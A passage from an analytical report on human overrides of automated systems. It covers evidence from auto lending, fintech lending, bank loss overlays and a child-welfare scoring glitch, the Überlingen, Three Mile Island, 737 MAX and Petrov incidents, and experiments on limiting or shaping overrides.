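Her published averages imply that about 2.1% of the loans made before the pandemic defaulted within 24 months, compared with about 0.6% of those made afterwards. Before the pandemic, the default rate was 2.5% just below the cut-offs and 1.8% just above them, a gap of 0.7 points. If both rates then fell by the same proportion, the gap would have shrunk to about 0.2 points. Borrowers above the cut-offs would seem to have lost 0.5 points of their advantage, although neither method had become worse. Dividing 0.5 by the 5.6-point jump in automation gives about 9 points, almost exactly Khoei's estimate of 9.1.

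Controlling for credit scores would solve this problem if the control allowed scores to matter less when defaults are rare. Khoei lets the effects of the lender, state, vehicle and borrower's income change over time, but holds the effect of the score fixed. The calculation above uses rounded averages, so it doesn't prove that her result comes from the general fall in defaults, but it does make the result much less certain. The gap between the methods narrowed again in the third year. Khoei attributes this to lenders updating their models, but a return to more normal default rates would also narrow the gap.

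Khoei also compared lenders that fully automate underwriting, such as Capital One and Ford Credit, with lenders that use both automated and human underwriting, such as Toyota and GM Financial. This comparison covers 4.45 million loans and does let the influence of credit scores change over time. During the pandemic, the share of loans defaulting within 12 months rose by 1.2 percentage points at the fully automated lenders relative to the mixed ones, and the share defaulting within 36 months rose by 2.6 points. The relative increase was largest among borrowers with low credit scores, although human underwriters had done worst on risky loans in the randomised car-lending study.

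Before the pandemic, however, 8.3% of the mixed lenders' loans defaulted within 36 months, compared with 2.2% at the fully automated lenders. If defaults had fallen by the same proportion at both groups of lenders, the gap would again have narrowed and made the automated lenders look worse.

### What the human underwriters did

Khoei attributes the human advantage to caution. After the pandemic began, automated loans became larger than manual loans to similar borrowers, and larger relative to the value of the car. She infers that people cut the amounts they lent while the software kept lending as before. She says people also shortened repayment periods, but that difference was not statistically significant. Interest rates on automated loans rose by about 3 percentage points relative to those on manual loans, perhaps because lenders wanted to be paid for the extra risk. The higher payments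 may have caused some of the defaults.

If smaller loans explain the lower default rate, the underwriters may have been no better at telling reliable borrowers from unreliable ones. A lender could have gotten much the same benefit by capping loans in its software at, say, 90% of a car's value. Someone would still have had to notice that conditions had changed, but not to review each application. Khoei suggests that underwriters also discounted inflated credit scores and anticipated layoffs in particular industries, which is plausible, but loan records don't show an underwriter's reasoning.

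The records don't show overrides either. They label each loan as automated or manual but don't include what the software would have done with the manual ones, so they reveal neither h nor f. They also have the selective labels problem. If cautious underwriters turned away many people who would have repaid, Khoei's default rates would make those underwriters look better than they were.

Even if people judged better, lenders had limited capacity for manual review. Existing underwriters couldn't take on much more work, new ones needed a lot of training, and fully automated lenders had nobody to pass applications to. Khoei reports that lenders moved only 2.6 percentage points of loans from automated to manual review.

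They may not have moved any. The 2.6-point fall is for fully automated lenders relative to mixed ones, so, taken literally, it means that the mixed lenders automated more. The averages for Nissan and Volkswagen also imply more automation, with the automated share of loans near the cut-offs rising from about 28% before the pandemic to 41% afterwards.

### Online lenders that stopped lending

Lenders without human underwriters could still stop lending. In *Models behaving badly*, Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz (2025) studied a website through which American small businesses apply to dozens of online lenders, whose models use only hard information. In March 2020, twice as many businesses applied as a year earlier, and on paper they were better credit risks. The lenders kept loan amounts and repayment periods about the same and raised interest rates only in the last week of March, by about a twentieth.

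The share of applicants who received at least one offer fell from 48% at the start of March to 14% by the end of the month. The number of loans fell by 80% between February and the last week of March. A typical lender kept lending at its February pace and then suddenly stopped.

Ben-David and colleagues conclude that the lenders relied on their models until they realised that the models no longer worked. An earlier version of the study, *Why Did Small Business FinTech Lending Dry Up During the COVID-19 Crisis?* (Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz, 2021), argued instead that lending dried up mainly because the lenders were short of money. Online lenders have no deposits, so they borrow the money they lend or sell their loans to investors, and both sources can fail in a crisis.

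A loss of funding fits the details better than distrust of the models. Lenders that specialised in risky borrowers generally stopped first, as one would expect if defaults on their existing loans cut off their funding. Strong applicants also lost their chance of an offer about as fast as weak ones, although a lender that had money but distrusted its model could have charged more or kept lending to the safest businesses. Lenders did become slightly more selective, mainly against restaurants, but this explained only a small part of the fall in lending. The halt is therefore poor evidence that managers recognised a failing model and sensibly switched it off.

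Banks kept lending to small businesses. They knew many of their borrowers personally, which may have helped them judge which businesses would survive. But they also had deposits, which usually grow in a crisis, so it's unclear from their record how much was due to human judgement and how much to having money to lend.

Whatever the reason, halting all lending is the crudest possible override. It uses a stop right on every approval at once and blocks the good loans along with the bad, so h and f are both 100%. With e as the default rate among approved borrowers, B as the loss on a bad loan and C as the profit on a good one, the earlier condition for overriding to pay becomes

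e > C/(B + C).

If a bad loan loses $50 for every $100 lent and a good one earns $10, a lender gains by stopping lending once more than one borrower in six would default. The lender doesn't have to know which borrowers would default, so stopping makes sense when a model can no longer rank applicants and losses are likely to be high.

That calculation leaves out the effect on borrowers. A business that can't get a loan may be unable to pay its staff. In March 2019 the average applicant on the website had $18,065 in the bank and paid out about $73,000 a month, so its cash would have lasted about a week without new income. The government's rescue programme for small businesses became law on 27 March 2020, after most of the fall in lending.

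### Overlays on modelled losses

Banks also override models when they estimate future losses. Under the international accounting standard IFRS 9, a bank must set money aside for the losses it expects, even on loans that borrowers are still repaying. A model estimates these losses, mostly from past defaults. An *overlay* is an adjustment the bank makes to the model's estimate. If the model predicts losses of €90 million and managers add €30 million for firms that a lockdown might ruin, the overlay is a quarter of the total.

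In *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024), the European Central Bank (ECB) reviewed 51 of the banks it supervises. Overlays, the adjustments banks make to their models' loss estimates, made up about a quarter of the money set aside for loans in good standing. This share had not visibly fallen since the pandemic. Concerns about energy supplies, inflation and war had replaced those about the pandemic.

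The ECB considers a well-founded overlay the best way to handle a risk for which there is little data. It thinks that forcing such a risk into a model makes the model worse, and that ignoring the risk is worst of all. Some banks account for new risks only through their forecast of the whole economy, which the ECB considers too crude. A trade war, for example, could bankrupt exporters while national income hardly changes.

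The ECB's supervisors were less happy with how banks set their overlays. Some banks had no sound method and relied too heavily on purely subjective estimates. The share of banks that ignored a risk, or dismissed it as unimportant without proper analysis, ranged from 2% to 30% depending on the risk. Many banks also used information about a new risk to estimate their losses but not to decide which loans had become riskier.

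Banks may also use overlays to manage their reported profits. A bank can add to its overlay in a good year and release the money in a bad one, which makes its profits look steadier. At the end of 2023, banks with higher profits before these deductions tended to have larger overlays, but the models' own estimates did not rise with profits. The ECB takes the correlation as a sign of smoothing. The evidence is indirect, because the ECB compared different banks on a single date, while smoothing happens within one bank over several years.

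Even a bank that wants to smooth its profits may happen to set an accurate overlay. Researchers could check this by calculating the overlay's forecast value added from the model's original estimate, the overlay and the losses that followed. For 2020, though, this test could mislead, because public support helped borrowers through the crisis. Managers who added a large overlay that spring may have judged the danger correctly but still overestimated the losses.

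## What people did when automated systems failed or raised an alarm

In 2020, lenders' models worked as designed, but conditions had changed. In other cases the algorithm itself is faulty. It is hard to study whether people notice such faults, because researchers can't ethically give wrong scores to staff who are deciding whether a child is safe. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff making these decisions received wrong scores by accident.

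### Wrong risk scores on a child-welfare hotline

Staff on the county's hotline decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, a statistical tool began giving them a score from 1 to 20 based on the family's records. The tool predicted whether the authorities would later remove a child from the home or receive another report. If the score for risk of removal was 18 or higher, a flag marked the investigation as mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

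Some of the scores were wrong because database queries sometimes returned zero instead of details of a family's history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the inputs from the county's records to estimate the scores staff should have seen. These estimates are imperfect because some records had changed for ordinary reasons, such as staff identifying a different person as the suspected abuser. Most of the errors in the scores staff saw were small.

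Staff overrode the mandatory flag, by not investigating, in 34% of all flagged cases and 43% of those flagged by mistake. These figures resemble f and h, but "mistake" here means only that the tool had miscalculated. Overriding a correctly calculated flag could still be the right decision, because the score didn't include what the caller had just said.

Staff seemed much better at catching scores that were too low. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of cases whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. After investigation, the county offered services to more than half of the families with underestimated scores and 15% of the others.

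An extended version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) made these findings less certain. The glitch hadn't affected families at random. Those with underestimated scores were at higher risk than even their corrected scores suggested, so staff may have been responding to worrying calls. The odds of an investigation were 1.7 times as high for these families as for others with the same corrected score. Investigated families in this group also had 2.8 times the odds of receiving services or having an old case reopened, so the overrides were probably good decisions, whatever prompted them.

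In the later analysis, staff also investigated the 41 cases with mistaken flags more often than similar cases without a flag, though the difference did not pass the researchers' strict test for significance. The mistaken flags may have pushed staff towards investigating. This is compatible with the earlier result, because staff may have followed mistaken flags less often than correct ones yet still investigated more families than they would have without any flag. With only 41 cases, the gap between 57% and 66% could also easily be chance.

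The staff apparently corrected many of the fault's effects without knowing it existed. They saw only the final score, but they had heard the call and could look up the family's history in the county's database, where it was correct. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the staff might have spotted the fault if the screen had also shown the inputs.

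Both papers cite a study by Bushway and colleagues in which people caught errors in the opposite direction. Maryland judges who received miscalculated sentencing recommendations tended to follow those that were mistakenly low for violent offences and to discount those that were mistakenly high.

### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing cargo plane with two pilots were flying level at 36,000 feet on paths that crossed near the town of Überlingen in southern Germany. Unlike the hotline staff, who had time to check a second source, the crews had less than a minute to respond.

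Both aircraft had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that detects other aircraft from their radio signals. It first warns of nearby traffic and then, if a collision seems likely, issues a *resolution advisory*, a spoken instruction such as "climb, climb". When both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate their instructions so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

The German air accident investigator's account, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), gives the times to the second:

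| Seconds before the collision | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The air traffic controller begins instructing the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb; the Tupolev's pilot is already starting down |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the instruction to climb; the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down |
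| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent by radio, but the controller doesn't notice |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people |

The Tupolev's crew had been discussing the other aircraft for well over a minute and thought they had it in sight. They did not consider that the other pilots were very probably getting a TCAS instruction to descend. The controller then misstated which side the other aircraft was on. The copilot questioned the descent twice, but he had no official role on the flight and nobody took up his objection.

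The controller knew even less, because TCAS did not send its instructions to the ground. He was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested, and trying to arrange the landing of a delayed Airbus. He didn't know that his visual conflict alert was off for maintenance. It would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger on his own system but could not get through by phone.

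BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, although late, would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The TCAS instructions would also have worked if both crews had followed them. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the other crew followed TCAS. If the other aircraft followed TCAS and descended, the Tupolev could avoid it by climbing but not by descending. If the other aircraft stayed level, either manoeuvre would separate them. The Tupolev's crew therefore had nothing to gain by going against TCAS, but they could see this only if they knew how the system coordinated the two aircraft.

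The Tupolev crew's written guidance didn't make clear whether to follow the controller or TCAS. The aircraft's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and BFU found the international rules incomplete and partly contradictory. Eurocontrol, Europe's air traffic organisation, already knew of the danger. Before the accident, it had prepared *ACAS Bulletin 1* (Law, 2002), which described an earlier case in which a controller's instruction was the opposite of the TCAS advisory.

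In October 2002 BFU recommended that pilots follow a TCAS advisory whatever the controller says, unless doing so is too dangerous. Guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, now has the same rule and also requires pilots to tell the controller at once when an advisory makes them leave their assigned path. BFU also recommended sending advisories to controllers' screens automatically, because the controller had not noticed the Boeing crew's radio report, which came 23 seconds after the advisory.

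### How often pilots follow collision-avoidance instructions

Pilots do not always follow collision-avoidance (TCAS) advisories, despite a clear rule to do so. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 initial advisories from a year of flights over the busiest part of Europe. FlightGlobal reported that after eight seconds, pilots had complied correctly with only 38% of the advisories. They had not followed 24% and had apparently done the opposite of what another 33% instructed.

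The last figure is misleading because the strict method can count a pilot who responds correctly as having done the opposite of what TCAS instructed. For example, if an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when TCAS instructs the pilot to level off, the pilot has five seconds to react under the standard and should then reduce the climb rate by about 483 feet per minute every second. A pilot who does exactly this will still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute eight seconds after the instruction.

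Michalski and Drozdowski therefore also used a method that allows for reaction time and the limits of acceleration. The table combines their results for 1,029 advisories, eight seconds after each began.

| Advisory | Followed | Weak response | No response | Opposite | Excessive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Climb or descend (270) | 31% | 39% | 23% | 3% | 3% |
| Level off (759) | 63% | 28% | 4% | under 1% | 5% |
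| All (1,029) | 55% | 31% | 9% | 1% | 4% |

On this measure, pilots ignored or went against about one in four instructions to climb or descend, though they almost never did the opposite of what they were told. Crews in level flight, as both crews were at Überlingen, responded worst. Of 38 such crews told to climb or descend, two complied fully and 24 made no marked change.

Radar data don't show why some pilots didn't respond to advisories. Some may have seen the other aircraft and judged that it would pass safely, which American rules accept as a reason for not responding. Others may have learned to discount advisories. An instruction to level off typically comes when two aircraft are approaching each other quickly but are already cleared to level off 1,000 feet apart. Pilots who get one may reasonably think they were about to level off anyway, much as doctors come to expect drug alerts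 to be pointless.

Following a TCAS instruction to climb or descend seems to have helped. Michalski and Drozdowski looked at encounters in which the aircraft passed within a nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. The average vertical gap was about 460 feet in the seven cases where pilots followed the instruction and 280 feet in the 26 where they didn't respond. In the two cases where pilots did the opposite, the gaps were 129 and 69 feet. These samples are tiny, and nobody estimated how far apart the same aircraft would have passed without TCAS. Compliance with instructions to level off had no clear relation to the gap, partly because the closest approach could come long afterwards.

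Earlier EUROCONTROL figures were somewhat better. Fortune (2015) reported that roughly 25% of pilots failed to take the correct action after a first warning and 36% after a follow-up warning. None of those incidents caused an accident. But a 2015 EUROCONTROL review of 90 cases in which aircraft had come too close rated seven as most severe. In two of those seven, a crew had not followed an advisory. No safety barrier had stopped either incident, and only luck prevented a collision.

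Manufacturers have responded partly by giving pilots less to do. Airbus describes one function that reduces the number of advisories in crowded airspace and another that helps crews follow the rest using the autopilot or the guidance on their displays.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the operators overrode a working safety system because a different part of the plant had misled them. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, but its fuel still gave off heat and needed cooling. A relief valve had opened to lower the pressure and then failed to close, so cooling water escaped through it.

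A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. It meant only that a signal to close had been sent. About two minutes into the accident, as the pressure fell, emergency pumps started automatically and forced water into the reactor.

The reactor was losing water, but steam forming inside the cooling system was pushing up the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the system's pressure. The operators were watching that level, and their training had stressed that they must never let the tank fill completely. They concluded that the system had too much water, and within a few minutes they shut off one emergency pump and sharply reduced the flow from the other.

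More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, so the operators were under a lot of pressure, but their mistake continued after the initial rush. The valve stayed open for over two hours until somebody closed a backup valve, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been a relatively minor incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

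Extra time didn't help because the operators kept fitting new readings to the same wrong explanation. They had no instrument that measured the water level in the reactor itself. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake in 1977, but that reactor was at low power and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer then urged the company to give operators clearer instructions, but the warning didn't reach Three Mile Island before the accident.

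American regulators afterwards restricted when operators could reduce emergency cooling. Once the pumps had started automatically, operators had to leave them running until other readings, such as temperature and pressure, showed that the water was safely below boiling point. Operators could still intervene, but they had to use a specific test rather than their general impression of the plant.

### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

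In the 737 MAX crashes, the pilots were right to fight the automation. Boeing had added software called MCAS but left it out of the pilots' manual. MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail, and it acted on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly showed the nose to be too high, MCAS pushed the nose down, paused when the pilot corrected it, and then pushed it down again.

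On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air flight took off from Jakarta with a faulty sensor, which caused MCAS, an automated flight-control system, to push the nose down repeatedly. The captain countered it more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were weaker. The aircraft crashed about 11 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

The same aircraft had suffered the same fault the night before, with a different crew and an extra pilot in the cockpit. That crew correctly used two switches to cut power to the motor moving the tail, then flew on to their destination by hand. They didn't need to know that MCAS existed, only that something was moving the tail and that cutting the power would stop it. However, they did not fully report what had happened, so the next crew did not know which remedy had worked.

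After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the American aviation regulator reminded pilots of the switches. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew had the same fault soon after take-off and used them to cut power to the motor that moves the tail. This did not make the aircraft safe, because MCAS had already moved the tail to point the nose down, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made the tail too hard to move back by hand. The crew restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

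The ability to override an automated system is of little use if pilots can't decide in time to keep the aircraft safe. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. According to a congressional investigation, one Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator. Real crews also faced a stall warning that shook the control column, and conflicting speed and altitude readings.

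The regulator let the aircraft fly again in the United States in November 2020, after Boeing limited the software. MCAS now compares two sensors and does not act if they disagree. It can push the nose down only once per event, and only as far as pilots can counter by pulling on the control column. Pilots must also practise handling such a failure in a simulator.

### A missile warning in 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre south of Moscow when a satellite warning system reported a missile launch from the United States, and soon four more. Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. A missile would have taken about half an hour to arrive, and ground radar could not have confirmed an attack for perhaps 15 minutes, until the missiles came over the horizon.

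Petrov reported that the alarm was false. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five. The satellite system was new and he didn't fully trust it, and the radars showed nothing. He later said he was never certain. Investigators eventually traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

His private information was unusually good, since he knew both how the system worked and what an attack should look like. Even before he considered any details, a false alarm was more likely than a real attack. If such a system gave one false alarm a year and a real attack came once a century, about 100 of every 101 alarms would be false. Dismissing every alarm would still be unsafe, because missing a real attack might be catastrophic, but reporting a false alarm as real might be catastrophic too.

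The story comes largely from Petrov's own interviews, since the Soviet authorities kept the incident secret. We also don't know what would have happened if he had reported an attack. He had no authority to launch missiles, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation. He may have prevented a nuclear war, as people often say, but only if nobody above him would have doubted the warning too.

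A bigger difficulty is that an officer who dismissed every alarm would have made the same correct decision that night. The incident shows a person overriding a wrong warning (h), but not how often the same person would dismiss a correct one (f). Überlingen and Three Mile Island show people overriding correct automation, but not how often similar overrides prevented an accident.

Official investigations begin with disasters, and journalists and historians remember dramatic rescues, so the thousands of occasions when somebody overrode a system and nothing came of it get little attention. The Lion Air flight of 28 October 2018, for example, is well known only because the aircraft crashed the next day. Such cases can explain in detail how an override succeeded or failed, but counting them can't show whether overrides do more good than harm. Radar records of collision-avoidance advisories are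 much better for estimating rates, although they contain almost no information about pilots' reasons.

### Who has priority

After the accidents, some rules gave priority to automated systems and others to people. Pilots must follow TCAS when it conflicts with a controller's instructions, and nuclear operators must leave emergency cooling running until specified conditions are met. On the 737 MAX, the regulator required changes that make the software easier for pilots to overpower.

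Much of the difference comes from what information the humans and the automated system each have in the time available. TCAS coordinates two aircraft within seconds, while the controller sees a radar picture that takes several seconds to update and may not know what instructions TCAS has given the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor, while the pilots could see that the instruments on the other side of the cockpit disagreed and could feel the aircraft pitching down. Always giving humans the final say would have been harmful at Überlingen, where two humans agreed on the wrong manoeuvre, but always giving it to the machine would have crashed the Lion Air flight that landed safely.

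Giving TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, priority matters only while it is working and switched on. Michalski and Drozdowski studied two weeks of airline flights and found that TCAS was out of service, switched off or missing on 1.4% of them. On another 0.6%, it was in a mode that warns of traffic but never tells the pilots what to do. The researchers believe most uses of this mode were crew mistakes.

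### Losing the skill to take over

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation tends to remove the practice people need for the emergencies it leaves to them. A designer automates whatever is easy to automate and gives the operator the rest, which includes noticing failures and taking over. But physical skill and the ability to recall the right knowledge quickly both fade without use. An operator who has spent months watching a process run smoothly may control it clumsily when it most needs careful handling.

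Watching an automated system is also a bad way to stay informed about it. Someone who controls a process by hand always has a fairly current picture of it, while someone who takes over suddenly has to build that picture first. People are poor at paying close attention for long to something that rarely changes. An alarm can call them back, but they start with little idea of how the trouble developed.

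Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. Most pilots, for example, seldom receive a collision avoidance (TCAS) advisory, and the harder kinds are rarer still. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Survey* found that training covered instructions to cross the other aircraft's altitude only about 30% of the time. Among pilots involved in cases where a crew hadn't followed an advisory, about 5% reported no TCAS training in the previous five years.

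General experience does not replace this practice. The Tupolev's commander had over 12,000 flying hours and the whole crew held the highest Russian performance class, but they had last trained on TCAS about a year and a half before the accident. BFU recommended that Russian crews practise in simulators equipped with the system. IATA planned to start giving airlines compliance figures from their own flight data in 2025, using the fairer method. These figures could show where pilots need more practice.

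The four emergencies don't prove that automation had eroded anyone's skill. The 737 MAX pilots faced a system they had never been told about or trained to handle, and the operators at Three Mile Island followed their training in a situation it didn't fit. To test Bainbridge's argument, researchers would have to compare people's performance before and after years of automated work, or compare people who learned the job with the machine to people who learned it without.

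Bainbridge also warned that early operators of automated plants relied on skills from years of manual work, which their successors would never acquire. The same may be true of the Allegheny hotline. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied the tool's first 17 months, when many of the staff had already learned to judge a family's records without a score. They ask whether people hired later would catch as many errors, but they can't tell from their data.

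## Tests of rules that limit or shape overrides

Regulators changed the rules on overriding after Überlingen, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX crashes, but couldn't run the old and new rules side by side to see which saved more lives. Researchers in other fields have made such comparisons, either by randomly assigning people different rules or by calculating what past overrides would have achieved under another rule. Nearly all of these studies took place in calm conditions, so most of their implications for emergencies are inferred.

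### Small changes within a limit

*Bounded adjustment* lets people change an algorithm's forecast up to a small limit. If software predicts sales of 200 and the limit is 5%, the planner can choose any figure from 190 to 210. The limit caps the damage from a bad override. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether bounded adjustment also makes people more willing to use the algorithm.

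Participants predicted high-school students' percentile ranks on a maths test and earned more for accuracy. They could use a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. In the first experiment, with 288 people, 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. The share was 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts completely.

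The second experiment, with 816 people, varied how much people could change the model's forecasts. When they couldn't make any changes, 47% chose the model. This rose to 71%, 71% and 68% when they could change forecasts by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles. People with a limit of 2 changed the forecasts by only 1.3 on average.

In the third experiment, 818 people made ten forecasts by an assigned method, saw how far off they had been, and then chose a method for ten more:

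| Method chosen for the second round | Average error (percentiles) |
| --- | --- |
| Model's forecasts, changed by up to 10 | 17.9 |
| Model's forecasts, unchanged | 18.2 |
| Model's forecasts, changed freely | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.5 |

People chose their own method, so these groups may have differed in other ways. But participants the researchers offered the limited version also did better than those offered the unlimited one. In the first round, people were just as satisfied with the limit as without it.

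The difference between 17.9 and 18.2 could easily be due to chance, so the participants' changes added little or nothing to accuracy. The benefit came from persuading people not to reject the model. A company that can require its staff to use a model might do equally well without letting them make changes, though people in the experiment liked that arrangement less.

These participants had no private information, and Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that a tight limit may not help people who know something important. They also didn't test time pressure, faults or changed conditions. If conditions changed suddenly, a limit would probably block the most valuable overrides. For example, if software forecasts sales of 100 and a lockdown raises demand to 200, a 10% limit lets the planner raise the forecast only to 110, which cuts the error from 100 to 90. A company could let a second person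 lift the limit, but that is untested.

### A drug alert that was hard to bypass

A hospital can also make overriding more difficult. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this with warfarin, a blood thinner, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can cause bleeding by strengthening warfarin's effect. According to HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, nearly 2,000 clinicians got one of two alerts when they ordered both drugs. One group saw an ordinary pop-up that they could easily dismiss, while the other had to phone the pharmacy before they could continue.

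According to Penn Medicine, 8,826 prescriptions for the two drugs set off 342 alerts. Clinicians dropped the order for at least ten minutes after 57.2% of the nearly unbypassable alerts in the phone-call group and 13.5% of the ordinary ones. The university's review board stopped the trial after about six months because four patients in the phone-call group had to wait for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin.

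Penn Medicine says the delays harmed nobody, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying the barrier "actually hurt people". Either way, four cases are too few to show how often such delays would cause serious harm.

The phone-call group received 194 of the alerts and abandoned 111 orders. Ordinary alerts would have stopped about 26 of those, so the barrier stopped roughly 85 more, or 21 for each of the four known delays. The benefit of stopping those 85 is unclear, because the trial mainly measured orders, not bleeds, and a doctor can sometimes give both drugs safely by monitoring the patient's blood closely. If only a few of the 85 patients would have come to harm, the four delays could outweigh the benefit.

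Strom's team did not vary how urgent the cases were or how busy the clinicians were. But the patients whose treatment was delayed needed it immediately, so the trial is the clearest warning against removing the override in urgent care. The delays would probably get worse in an emergency that also kept the pharmacy's phones busy. A hospital might avoid them by letting the first dose through and having a pharmacist check it afterwards, but the trial did not test this.

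### Reasons and prompts to think first

Making people give a reason is a milder barrier, and it may achieve little if any reason is accepted. Fildes and colleagues studied forecasts at four British companies. At three of them, the software had a field for notes, but planners filled it in irregularly and couldn't use it to explain their own past changes. The researchers suggest, but did not test, making planners choose a reason from a list, which might discourage small changes based on weak information. Among the Chinese loan officers, long notes were associated with better overrides, but officers who knew something useful probably had more to write.

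There is better evidence for prompts to think first. A *cognitive forcing function* is a step, such as a checklist, that interrupts a quick judgement and makes the person reason. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient for 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others had to click to see it, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds.

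The table gives the results for identifying the ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Suggestion with a forcing step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing steps made people much better at resisting wrong suggestions, raising h from 36% to 52%, but overall accuracy hardly changed. The figures imply that accuracy on the meals where the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%, so f rose from about 28% to 33%. Accepting every suggestion would have given 75% accuracy, higher than any group achieved.

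Participants found the forcing designs more complex and tended to resist wrong suggestions best in the designs they liked and trusted least. The designs mostly helped people who enjoy demanding thought. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can reduce both performance and trust.

Buçinca and colleagues did not report how long each decision took, but a 30-second wait per case adds 20 minutes to a list of 40. In the experiment with alien patients, answering before seeing the advice still seemed to help people working against a timer. They copied less bad advice than people who saw the advice immediately, but took about a third longer per puzzle.

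Asking people to decide before they see a recommendation can also backfire. The trauma clinicians who had already chosen a wrong answer mostly kept it when a correct recommendation appeared. Some decisions also leave no time for a pause. The Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds between the first TCAS instruction to climb and the collision. Buçinca and colleagues suggest saving the strongest prompts for the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision, which would at least limit the delay.

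### Correcting adjustments by formula

A company can let planners make any change and then shrink it by a formula based on their past errors. Fildes and colleagues estimated such formulas from about 80% of the four companies' records and tested them on the rest. They compared this method with halving every change and with cancelling the smallest half of the changes. The table gives average errors as percentages of actual sales.

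| Planners' change | Software alone | Planners' forecast | Every change halved | Estimated formula | Smallest changes cancelled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturers raised the forecast | 32.3% | 42.5% | 38.1% | 32.9% | 45.1% |
| Manufacturers lowered it | 52.6% | 29.8% | 49.3% | 28.6% | 36.0% |
| Retailer raised it | 30.3% | 47.7% | 38.5% | 27.4% | 47.3% |
| Retailer lowered it | 35.2% | 23.6% | 27.8% | 18.9% | 27.0% |

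Halving planners' adjustments improved the forecasts they had raised but worsened those they had lowered, because the downward adjustments were already too small. Cancelling small adjustments would save planners' time, but it usually increased the average error, even though many of those adjustments had no good reason behind them.

The estimated formula did best overall. With S as the software's forecast and F as the planner's, it has the form

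corrected forecast = a·S + b·(F − S).

In a version that pooled the manufacturers, a was close to 1 for both upward and downward changes, while b was 0.45 for upward changes and 0.99 for downward ones. If a planner raised a forecast from 100 to 140, the corrected forecast would be about 117. If the planner lowered it from 100 to 60, the corrected forecast would stay at 60.

Percentage errors make upward changes look worse than they are, so the table probably overstates the benefit of shrinking them. Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero Arenas (2010), in *Judgmental Adjustments to Demand Forecasts*, avoided this problem by using a different measure on a consumer-goods company's data. They found that upward changes reduced the typical product's error by about 12%, and downward ones by about 20%. A considerable part of the remaining error was predictable, and formulas that used only the adjustment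 removed a good deal of it. Fildes and colleagues later analyzed six studies and also found that correcting for bias improved adjusted forecasts.

Planners who know that a formula will shrink their changes may put less effort into them or exaggerate them. For example, if b is 0.45, a planner who wants to add 40 units can enter 89.

The formula also relies on planners continuing to make the same mistakes. None of these tests covered a sudden change in conditions, which could make its corrections wrong. If a planner had rightly doubled a forecast from 100 to 200 in March 2020, the formula would have cut it to about 144. The Federal Reserve's staff were too pessimistic in two of their judgements that year, so a correction for optimism would have made those worse. A company could switch the formula off in a crisis, but only after someone recognised the crisis.

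### Asking for the missing fact

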